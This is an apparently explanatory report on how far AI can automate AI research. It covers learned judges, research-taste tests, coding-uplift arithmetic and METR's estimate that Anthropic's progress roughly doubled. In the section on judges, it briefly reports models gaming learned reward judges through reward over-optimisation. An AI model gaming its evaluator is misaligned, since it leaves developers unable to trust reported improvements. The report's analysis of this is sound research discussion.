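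Completing a freelance project isn't the same as doing a whole job, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

In medical diagnosis, the answer to a difficult case may eventually become known, even though no program could have checked the doctor's reasoning at the time. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

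The study of Microsoft's system is strong evidence that AI can be good at gathering and weighing evidence outside coding, at least in simulation. It doesn't measure how well the system would do with real patients, or compare it with specialists in each disease. It also doesn't show whether the system's ability came from medical text, training on checkable problems or the way Microsoft organised the system's work. To find out whether training on checkable problems helped, researchers would have to train otherwise identical systems with and without those problems and give both the same cases.

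### Could coding tests stand in for all others?

*Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) offers a theoretical reason to think that checkable tasks might be enough. Its main theorem is that for any benchmark, some set of mathematics and coding tasks gives every AI system in a given class almost the same overall score as that benchmark does. The theorem assumes that nearly all the systems' outputs fall within a finite set, and that small changes in the pattern of results change the overall score only slightly.

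Coding tasks alone can reproduce any scoring rule, including an expert's marks for essays. For every possible output, a program can check for that exact text and award the mark it deserves. Mathematics alone can't do this, because a proof checker rejects everything that isn't a valid proof, so a brilliant essay and a terrible one would both get zero.

Writing the tests is difficult because someone must already know the correct scores. There are also far too many possible outputs to score one by one. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 different 20-word answers. The theorem shows that suitable tests exist, but it gives no practical way to find them when nobody can yet score the work.

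Chojecki also suggests that compact coding datasets could eventually replace much of the broader material models train on. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which is about measuring ability, not acquiring it. A set of coding tests could rank essay writers perfectly without teaching anyone to write. The suggestion also conflicts with results from Yin and colleagues, who trained on mathematics and general questions rather than code.

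### An engineering problem or a ceiling?

One view is that missing tests are an engineering problem. People already turn vague aims into specific checks, and AI can help them do it faster. In *Reward Engine* (2026), an agent drafts its own checks for tasks such as reconciling spreadsheets, then tries them on examples with known verdicts before relying on them. If it repairs a check, the new version must still judge the earlier examples correctly. The evaluator doesn't have to be as capable as the model it trains. Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with a judge about a fifth of its size, which was enough because specific rubrics made judging easier. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiments, models also did much better than the weaker models that taught them.

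The opposing view is that a model can improve only as far as its learned judge can tell better work from worse. Suppose a judge can tell a poor research plan from a good one, but not a good one from an excellent one. Once a model reliably writes good plans, excellent ones earn no extra reward, and further training leads to reward over-optimisation. A better judge lets the model improve further before this happens. In line with this, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong judge reduced gaming but did not end it.

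The evidence suggests that people can raise the ceiling on improvement, but doing so takes information that the old judge lacked, such as expert answers, details found by closer inspection, or real-world results. Whether self-improvement slows therefore depends partly on how hard that information is to get. If better models make careful checking easier, the judge may keep up with them. But progress will depend on scarce experts or long experiments if nothing else can separate good work from excellent work.

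Cao and Yang argue that some ideas are a harder problem because no current evaluator can recognise their value, however much is spent on evaluation. The value of concepts such as entropy and information became clear only through later theories and technologies that partly depended on them. An evaluator trained on earlier work would have been unlikely to reward these concepts when they were new. Cao and Yang acknowledge that the program DreamCoder already invents reusable pieces of code and keeps those that help with later tasks, but it works on a narrow set of problems and relies on an evaluator that people supply. For wider use, they suggest letting many exploratory agents keep seemingly useless ideas long enough for a use to appear. Someone would still have to decide how many such ideas to keep and for how long.

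## Can AI decide which research is worth doing?

Every improvement loop works on a question that somebody chose, and in the projects where AI agents have done best, people chose it. Anthropic says people have the advantage in research judgement "for now". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but people there still set the research priorities.

Evidence so far suggests that models have become good at choosing the next step in an ongoing investigation but are worse at choosing what to investigate. There is little evidence on whether they can tell when to abandon an investigation.

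### Five kinds of decision

Research judgement covers several decisions, some of which get feedback much sooner than others. The table uses the example of a team whose model makes mistakes in long calculations.

| Decision | Example | What would show whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a direction | Suggest that the model fails because its training examples skip steps | The project's results, perhaps months later, though they reveal nothing about ideas that nobody suggested |
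| Rank proposals | Put that idea ahead of 19 others | The results of all 20 projects, if somebody pays for the low-ranked ones too |
| Choose the next experiment | Write out the missing steps and retrain a small model | The experiment's result, often within hours or days |
| Interpret a result | Decide whether a two-point gain is real | Repeated runs and fresh tests |
| Abandon a question | Drop the idea after several failures | Often nothing, because the work stops |

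Anthropic's staff take on harder decisions as they gain experience. A new employee might fix a broken button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter.

On the most open-ended tasks staff gave Claude, where the engineer wasn't sure what the answer would look like, it succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The figure is approximate because another copy of Claude decided what counted as success and the mix of tasks changed over time. Even in these cases, an engineer had noticed the problem and decided it was worth solving.

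### Why ranking is closer to checking than proposing is

Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into two problems. One is verification, which better evaluators can help with. The other is deciding what deserves evaluation at all, which comes before verification, and the verification hierarchy does not help with it.

Ranking research proposals falls mostly under the verification problem, because a ranker orders finished proposals much as a model judge scores finished answers. Once some of the projects have results, developers can compare those results with the ranking and train the ranker to do better. But if a laboratory runs only the top-ranked projects, it never learns which rejected ideas would have worked.

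People can't correct an AI that proposes research ideas the way they can correct one that ranks them. If the best idea is missing from the list, the ranking AI may score every proposal accurately without anyone noticing the omission.

A simple model shows how the two skills combine. Suppose the true values of proposals follow a bell curve, and a ranker picks the proposal it scores highest. The ranker's accuracy is the correlation between its scores and the true values, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. The table gives the average true value of the chosen proposal, in standard deviations above the mean of all proposals.

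| Number of proposals | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.6 | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |

Doubling the ranker's accuracy helps about as much as increasing the number of proposals from six to 100. Each additional proposal helps less than the one before, so a system that can produce thousands of ideas overnight still depends heavily on accurate ranking.

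The proposals also have to differ from one another, because if they vary half as much in value, every number in the table halves, even with a perfect ranking. Cao and Yang cite studies in which language models' research ideas were narrow and mostly combined existing ideas, in a pattern unlike that of human researchers. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents also converged on similar ideas until people gave each one a different starting point.

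The bell curve probably understates how much variety matters, because in real research a few ideas may be worth far more than all the others together. A ranker trained on ordinary projects will also have had the fewest examples of such ideas in its training data.

### Anthropic's next-step test

The best quantitative evidence on research judgement concerns the choice of the next step. Anthropic collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as tracing repeated crashes during training or explaining a low benchmark score. From each session, it picked a moment when the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray for a while.

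Anthropic then showed several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher suggested the better step. Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

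These percentages don't mean that the models had better judgement than the researchers. Suppose a model and a researcher each pick a sensible step 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the researcher goes wrong, the model will still pick a sensible step 80% of the time, so it will win at least 80% of those comparisons. On these assumptions, a model that won only 64% would be worse than the researcher overall. Real detours probably happen at difficult moments, when a model is also more likely to go wrong, so the assumptions are too generous to the researchers. But this test can't show who would win at an ordinary moment.

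Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other, which Anthropic does by using the researchers' choices as a fixed baseline. The rise from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 more wins out of 129 moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

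Another difficulty is that the judge had information showing that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so any flaws in it could stay hidden. Judging in hindsight can also make a lucky guess look like good judgment. If a faulty disk caused a crash, a suggestion to check the disk looks excellent afterwards, even if the network was the more likely cause given what was known at the time. The judge was also a Claude model evaluating other Claude models, so it may have been biased toward their writing style.

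Such biases would raise every model's score, so they wouldn't produce an upward trend unless newer models also wrote more persuasively. A better version of the test would restart each session from a saved copy, carry out both suggestions and compare the results. It would also include moments when the researcher chose well.

Anthropic argues that the test is relevant because day-to-day research is largely a chain of such decisions. If mistakes are permanent, a long chain will probably fail, since someone who makes the right choice 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of making 20 right choices in a row. But research seldom requires every choice to be right. The researchers in these sessions all took a wrong turn and recovered from it, and the test doesn't measure whether the models would have noticed the mistake as soon as the researchers did.

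### Designing evaluations and weighing arguments

METR has tried tasks that are harder to check automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of what public models can contribute to AI research, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI models, and METR's researchers then scored the designs. Press accounts differ on whether any design was useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.

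If that account is right, this failure matters more than failure on most other tasks, because a self-improvement loop depends on its evaluator. A system that can't design a useful evaluation needs people to supply a new one whenever the old one stops working. But METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so their standard may be high. Blindly grading the system's work alongside first drafts by human researchers would show how often people meet that standard.

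In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, which suggests that ranking isn't always the easy part of research judgement. Scoring an argument resembles checking an answer, but philosophers disagree about what makes an argument good, and no later experiment can settle the disagreement. Ranking research proposals falls between these two cases, because experts disagree about proposals too, but some of the projects eventually produce results.

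The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that understanding them properly would take much more work.

METR (2026) found a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5 when testing it before its June release. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

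The A-Evolve-Training agents did recover from a misleading score, but they had instructions on which measure to trust. The agents that METR tested had to decide for themselves what success meant, which is closer to what a researcher does at the start of a project.

### Too many papers for people to judge

Human experts ultimately have to judge the results of tasks like these, and AI is making their time scarcer. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, its public list for the 2027 edition had 1,665 submissions. If total reviewing time stays the same, each paper will get less than half as much as before.

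In explaining its new policies, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, the committee limited each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Every paper also needs a video of one author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

With the video requirement, authors can no longer submit papers as fast as a model can write them, because somebody has to learn each argument well enough to present it. The committee calls the rules experimental, and the long list of submissions suggests that they haven't discouraged many people so far.

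Better proof checkers would do only part of the committee's work, because the committee would still have to decide which of 1,665 results deserve other researchers' attention. AI reviewers could do some of that ranking, but they may share the preferences of the models that helped write the papers. AI laboratories will face the same problem if their agents produce more findings than senior staff can assess.

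### Knowing when to stop

Deciding to abandon a question takes a different kind of judgement, because an experiment may fail when the idea is wrong or when the idea is right but needs a different experiment.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that an idea is sound, and that each experiment on a sound idea has a 20% chance of working. After ten failures in a row, the chance that the idea is sound falls to about 10% by Bayes' rule. If each experiment had only a 5% chance of working, it would fall to about 37%. Whether to stop therefore depends on how soon a sound idea should show some success, which the team can't work out from the failures alone. Experienced researchers estimate it from similar projects.

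Whether to abandon a project also depends on the alternatives. A team should switch after a single failure if it has an equally promising idea that needs no preparation, but it should be more patient if switching would take months of preparation. An agent that sees only its own project can't weigh it against the alternatives.

A test with a clear score can make persistence look like good judgement. In Anthropic's exercise on speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored poorly mainly because it stopped too early. Continuing had little downside in that exercise, and every improvement was visible immediately. An agent trained on such tasks might learn to keep going, which would waste a lot of resources in a project with no solution.

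Abandoning a question while the work is going well is even harder. An AI system could keep raising its score on a benchmark after the benchmark has stopped reflecting anything that users need. Even if every check were accurate and each new version improved on the chosen measure, nothing in the loop would reveal that the question was no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their classification of self-improving systems has this limitation. It records what a system improves and who confirms the improvement, but it takes the objective as given.

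So far, people have decided which research is worth doing. For example, Anthropic stopped running research tests that were no longer hard enough for its models, even though the models could have kept improving their scores.

Chen and colleagues also point to research on "scientific amnesia", in which a system improves from one research campaign to the next without accumulating any knowledge of method. Such a system might abandon a failed approach and later try it again, because it kept the improved result but not the reason the approach had failed.

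### Can anyone define an interesting question?

If researchers could state exactly what makes a question worth asking, a machine could use that definition to evaluate questions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this since the early 1990s. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2009), he proposed that something is interesting to the extent that an observer is learning to describe it more briefly.

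Suppose a system needs 1,000 bits to record a set of observations, then discovers a pattern that cuts this to 700. It earns a reward of 300. It earns nothing for random noise, which no pattern can shorten, or for a pattern it already knows, which offers no further savings. The reward therefore directs the system towards things it doesn't yet understand but can learn.

This is a reasonable account of curiosity, but a curious system may still choose unimportant questions. It could make steady progress by learning the bus timetables of one city after another. Research on AI needs questions whose answers help with other questions.

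Cao and Yang try to capture this usefulness in a definition of when a new concept is worth adding to a system's vocabulary. Their first condition compares the length of solutions with and without the concept, over a group of problems:

length of the concept's definition + total length of solutions that use it < total length of solutions without it

Suppose the definition takes 60 symbols and shortens each solution from 100 symbols to 70. For one problem, the concept raises the total from 100 symbols to 130. For two problems, the totals are equal, and for three, the concept saves 30 symbols. A concept has to be reusable to pass, which rules out inventing a new word for every case.

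Cao and Yang's second condition is that the concept must make some problems solvable that the system couldn't solve before within its search budget. They treat an unsolved problem as having a solution of infinite length. Taken literally, this makes the first condition unreliable. If a group contains a previously unsolvable problem, the old total is infinite, so any concept that makes the whole group solvable passes, however long its definition. If even one problem stays unsolved, even a useful concept fails because both totals are infinite. Comparing lengths only for problems that the system could already solve would fix this.

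A more serious difficulty is that someone has to decide which problems belong in the group. Researchers introduced attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, in 2014 to improve machine translation. It was useful for translation, but everything people have since built with it makes it one of the most valuable ideas in the field. The definition gives the right answer only if the evaluator already knows what the concept will later be good for, which a researcher with good judgement has to guess.

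Cao and Yang also allow for preferences, such as for simplicity, symmetry or reusable ideas, that narrow the search before any results arrive. In their equation, a system weighs these preferences against how far each step takes it towards its goal. They call the equation schematic, and it doesn't specify how strong each preference should be. Even so, it comes close to describing what people mean by research taste. A system could learn the strengths from past research, but it might then undervalue ideas that break with that research.

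According to Cao and Yang, no current system could invent the concept of number if it had never been trained on mathematics and saw only scenes with five apples, seven chairs or three people. They don't report an experiment, and it would be hard to run one on a leading model, since all of them were trained on a great deal of mathematics. The thought experiment mainly shows how difficult it is to tell whether a model has invented a concept or reproduced it from its training data.

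### Will judgement follow the other skills?

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another capability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny and working out what other people believe, which models also used to do badly. It says that every capability it can measure has followed the same upward curve, including less tangible ones such as code quality.

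This evidence is weaker than it appears because nobody has good measurements of the parts of research judgement that people disagree about. We would expect the measurable skills to rise steadily whether or not the disputed ones were rising too. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement. In one of several futures it describes, which it considers unlikely, more computing power and data don't produce the quality that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and progress has to wait for a new idea.

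Anthropic also argues that AI may not need great research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is already good at this. If people set the direction, a small share of the work, and AI does the rest, each researcher can steer far more work.

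The argument is a convincing reason to expect faster progress with people still in charge, but it doesn't show that the process could run without them. Incremental research also involves choosing what to scale up and which fault to fix first, and poor choices waste experiments that may each occupy a cluster for days. If each new run of small improvements starts with an occasional large idea, a system that doesn't produce such ideas would eventually run out of small improvements to make.

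Sceptics doubt that developers can train this kind of judgement at all. The LessWrong forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a version of the argument that is common among researchers: even peer review often can't establish how much an idea will matter, so the only reliable test is the idea's effect on the world over time. On this view, model judges, human preferences and simulated research won't be enough to train such judgement.

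Suppose 30% of the projects chosen by one method succeed, compared with 20% of those chosen by another. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a laboratory would need results from about 290 projects chosen by each method. If each project took six months and the laboratory ran 100 at a time, this would take about three years, whereas a model learning to program can get as many results in minutes. After three years, the methods being compared might be out of date.

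But by the same calculation, people couldn't acquire research judgement either, since no scientist completes hundreds of major projects. Scientists evidently learn from quicker and less reliable signals, such as small experiments, colleagues' objections and other people's failures. A model can read far more of this material than any person can, although researchers seldom publish the projects they gave up or say why. AI laboratories may soon have better records than the published literature, because their agents log every experiment, including failures.

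The claim that only time can judge an idea is therefore too strong, but delayed results still make training harder. Models have improved most clearly at decisions whose results arrive within hours, and developers can probably extend the same training to decisions whose results take days or weeks. Training models to choose a research programme is further off, because by the time the programme's results are in, the field has changed and the old examples may no longer apply.

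To test this directly, a laboratory could give models and experienced researchers the same information and have each choose several research directions. It would then pursue all of them with equal budgets, without telling the teams who had chosen which. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough agents and computing power to run small versions of this test now, on questions that take a few weeks to answer.

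## How much does faster coding speed up AI research as a whole?

AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which saves researchers a lot of time, but people still have to choose the research, plan experiments, wait for the results and interpret them. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Estimates of AI's share of that acceleration range from under half to about 80%.

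### Counting AI-written code

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that the company merged. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than from people. Company leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, have put the share at 90% or more.

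A high share of code written by Claude doesn't show that people get more done, since Claude could write every line while the total amount of code stayed the same. Output per person is more informative. The number of lines each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) puts it at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 8 times that level in the second quarter.

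Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the new code also does work that would otherwise have been left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But staff had presumably put off this kind of repair because other work mattered more, so Claude didn't save Anthropic four years of its most valuable labour.

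### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding and half on planning, reading and interpreting results. If coding becomes 8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 50 + 50/8 = 56.25 hours, so a researcher can finish 1.78 times as many projects. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 50 hours would remain, so the gain could never exceed 2. In general:

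gain = 1 ÷ (1 − b + b ÷ g)

Here b is the share of time originally spent on coding and g is how many times faster coding has become. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, staff already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now reviews proposed changes too, and the company found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This helps the human reviewers but is far from replacing them.

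The calculation assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Research is more flexible than that. When code is cheap, a researcher can run five quick tests instead of spending a week working out which one to run. Economists often describe inputs that can partly replace each other with a Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^b × other work^(1 − b)

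If b is 0.5 and the amount of other work stays the same, 8 times as much code gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the output. Each doubling of code raises output by about 41%, with no upper limit on output.

The figures 1.78 and 2.83 differ because they assume different elasticities of substitution. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 0 means the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, and 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas production function. Above 1, the inputs replace each other even more easily.

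### What an eightfold increase in code implies

Kwa noticed that Anthropic reported how much code people produce, which depends on both how fast they code and how much time they choose to spend coding. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with a fast coding tool will spend most of their time on whatever now limits their progress. If it is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding than before.

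If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers cut their coding from 50% of their time to 17%, so coding has to be about 23 times as fast to yield 8 times as much code. If the elasticity is 2, they spend 83% of their time coding, and it has to be only 4.8 times as fast for the same increase in code. Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a researcher produces with compute held fixed, is almost the same in both cases. The 23-fold speed-up brings less benefit for its size because code isn't what researchers lack when the elasticity is 0.5.

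Two equations connect these quantities, where s is the elasticity:

uplift = [b × g^(s − 1) + 1 − b]^(1 ÷ (s − 1))

code output = g^s ÷ uplift^(s − 1)

The table compares the uplift from coding 8 times as fast with the uplift from producing 8 times as much code, assuming coding was half the work. The last two columns show what the increase in code would imply.

| Elasticity | Uplift if coding is 8× as fast | Uplift if there is 8× as much code | Implied coding speed-up | Implied share of time spent coding |
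|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | Impossible | None | None |
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 114× | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 23× | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8× | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 4.8× | 83% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 3.07 | 4.2× | 95% |

An eightfold increase is impossible with fixed proportions because researchers could at most double their other work, and so could use at most twice as much code. Anthropic's staff probably spend more than 17% of their time coding, so Kwa also thinks elasticities below 0.5 are unlikely, which leaves an uplift close to 2.8.

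The range is narrow partly because Anthropic's figure happens to be close to a 7.4-fold increase in code output, which Kwa shows is about where the elasticity matters least. If output had risen 20-fold, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give an uplift of 3.4 to 6.0. Kwa thinks Anthropic may have passed a tenfold increase by the end of June 2026, so the method will become less precise as AI writes more code.

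The result also depends heavily on how much of the original work was coding. Under Cobb-Douglas, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of 2 if coding was a third of the work and 4 if it was two-thirds. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of the figures people considered reasonable when asked, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

### Is the extra code as useful as the old code?

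Kwa's simplest calculation assumes that each new line of code is as valuable as an old one. But AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code, such as a script for drawing a chart, more than work on code in which a subtle mistake could ruin a training run. A version of the model that separates the two gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (range 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. If that applied to Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of the code by the time output reached 2.5 times its old level, so wordier code can't account for most of the later rise to 8 times.

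Code that works but barely matters is a harder problem. METR staff have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check, which they would never have done by hand. Kwa's model allows for extra code being less valuable, but it assumes that people divide their time in the way that most advances research, when they may instead write code because it has become fun.

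The effects of these problems multiply. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and the uplift is only 1.6. Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely and suggests a central estimate of 2.5, although some colleagues at METR disagree.

All these estimates assume that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. AI clearly helps with some of that work, such as diagnosing failed runs, but there is less evidence that it helps experienced researchers choose what to do next. Anthropic repeated its next-step test on 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

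### Surveys and field studies

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

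People can even be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In METR's first trial, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. That result is too old to be good evidence about current agents, and METR has struggled to replace it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to join a follow-up trial because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so the researchers couldn't reliably measure how long each task took.

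The amount of code can also rise faster than the amount of finished software. Suppose AI lets a team write 2.8 times as much code. If coding is half the work of producing a release, the Cobb-Douglas formula predicts only about 67% more releases. The increase would be smaller if coding were less than half the work, or if testing, review and deciding what to build limited releases more than the formula implies.

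Developers may also write a lot of code that never reaches users. This matters less at an AI company than in an ordinary software project, because research code can be worth writing if it helps answer a question, even if someone runs it once and deletes it.

### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

A researcher who tests ideas faster still needs chips to test them on. The research speed-up, meaning the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress, is therefore usually smaller than the researcher uplift. A formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is one way to convert between them:

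research speed-up = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

"Labour" here is the researcher uplift, and "compute" is the growth factor of experiment compute (the computing power used to test research ideas). Doubling both doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, and doubling compute alone raises it by 37%. The table shows how different uplifts would affect the pace if compute stayed the same.

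| Basis for the estimate | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Eightfold code output, with two-thirds of it discounted | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Eightfold code output, taken at face value | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Uplift needed to double the pace | 3.52 | 2.0 |
| Median answer in Anthropic's March poll | 4 | 2.1 |

An eightfold increase in code thus less than doubles the pace of research, even before discounting verbose or useless code. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace of progress. The exponents are rough, though, and researchers disagree about how far labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

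### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Estimates based on code depend on assumptions about how research works. Measuring whether a company's models are improving faster is more direct. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR controlled the methods and conclusions.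 Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and did not otherwise pay it.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The newer internal models also make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more plausible, because the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos followed by a return to the old pace.

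The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted about equally well. If Anthropic had an unusually slow period before October 2025, normal progress afterwards would also look like acceleration. On the other hand, the company's models now score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

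When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. The estimate of 2 surprised some outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected improvement to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year.

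The benchmarks measure well-specified tasks, so the conclusion applies only to those. METR doesn't know how far the gains extend to less clearly defined work. Newsroom America reported that METR's tests that month found models weaker at tasks that require judgement. A company could double its progress on benchmarks without getting better at choosing research directions.

Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. The removed evidence may not be decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

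### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and on its own would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR called the 80% estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

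Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on how much AI contributed. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, the average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

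In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that METR's estimate would require an uplift of around 10. Capabilities improve partly through better software and partly through larger training runs. If software had provided half of the earlier progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software had provided two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

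Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so researchers with the same compute would need an uplift equal to the square of that figure, between 4 and 9. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the required uplift to perhaps 10.

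This is far above the uplift of about 2.5 that Kwa had estimated from code a few months earlier. Newer models and help with other tasks could explain part of the gap. METR's estimate could also be too high. Researchers may also have had more compute for their experiments, and so would have needed less help from AI.

Tadepalli (2026) defends this last explanation in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a company has good reason to double its experiment compute so they can test the extra ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, AI alone would raise the pace by 46%, while AI and the extra compute together would double it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

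METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that 55% of that share belongs to AI and 45% to compute. On this split, AI accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration, compute for 36%, and other factors for the remaining 20%.

The explanation would also help reconcile the estimates. If uplift and experiment compute each rose to 2.5 times their old trend, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast under the formula. That would double the pace of overall progress if software had previously provided two-thirds of it, so a tenfold uplift would not be needed.

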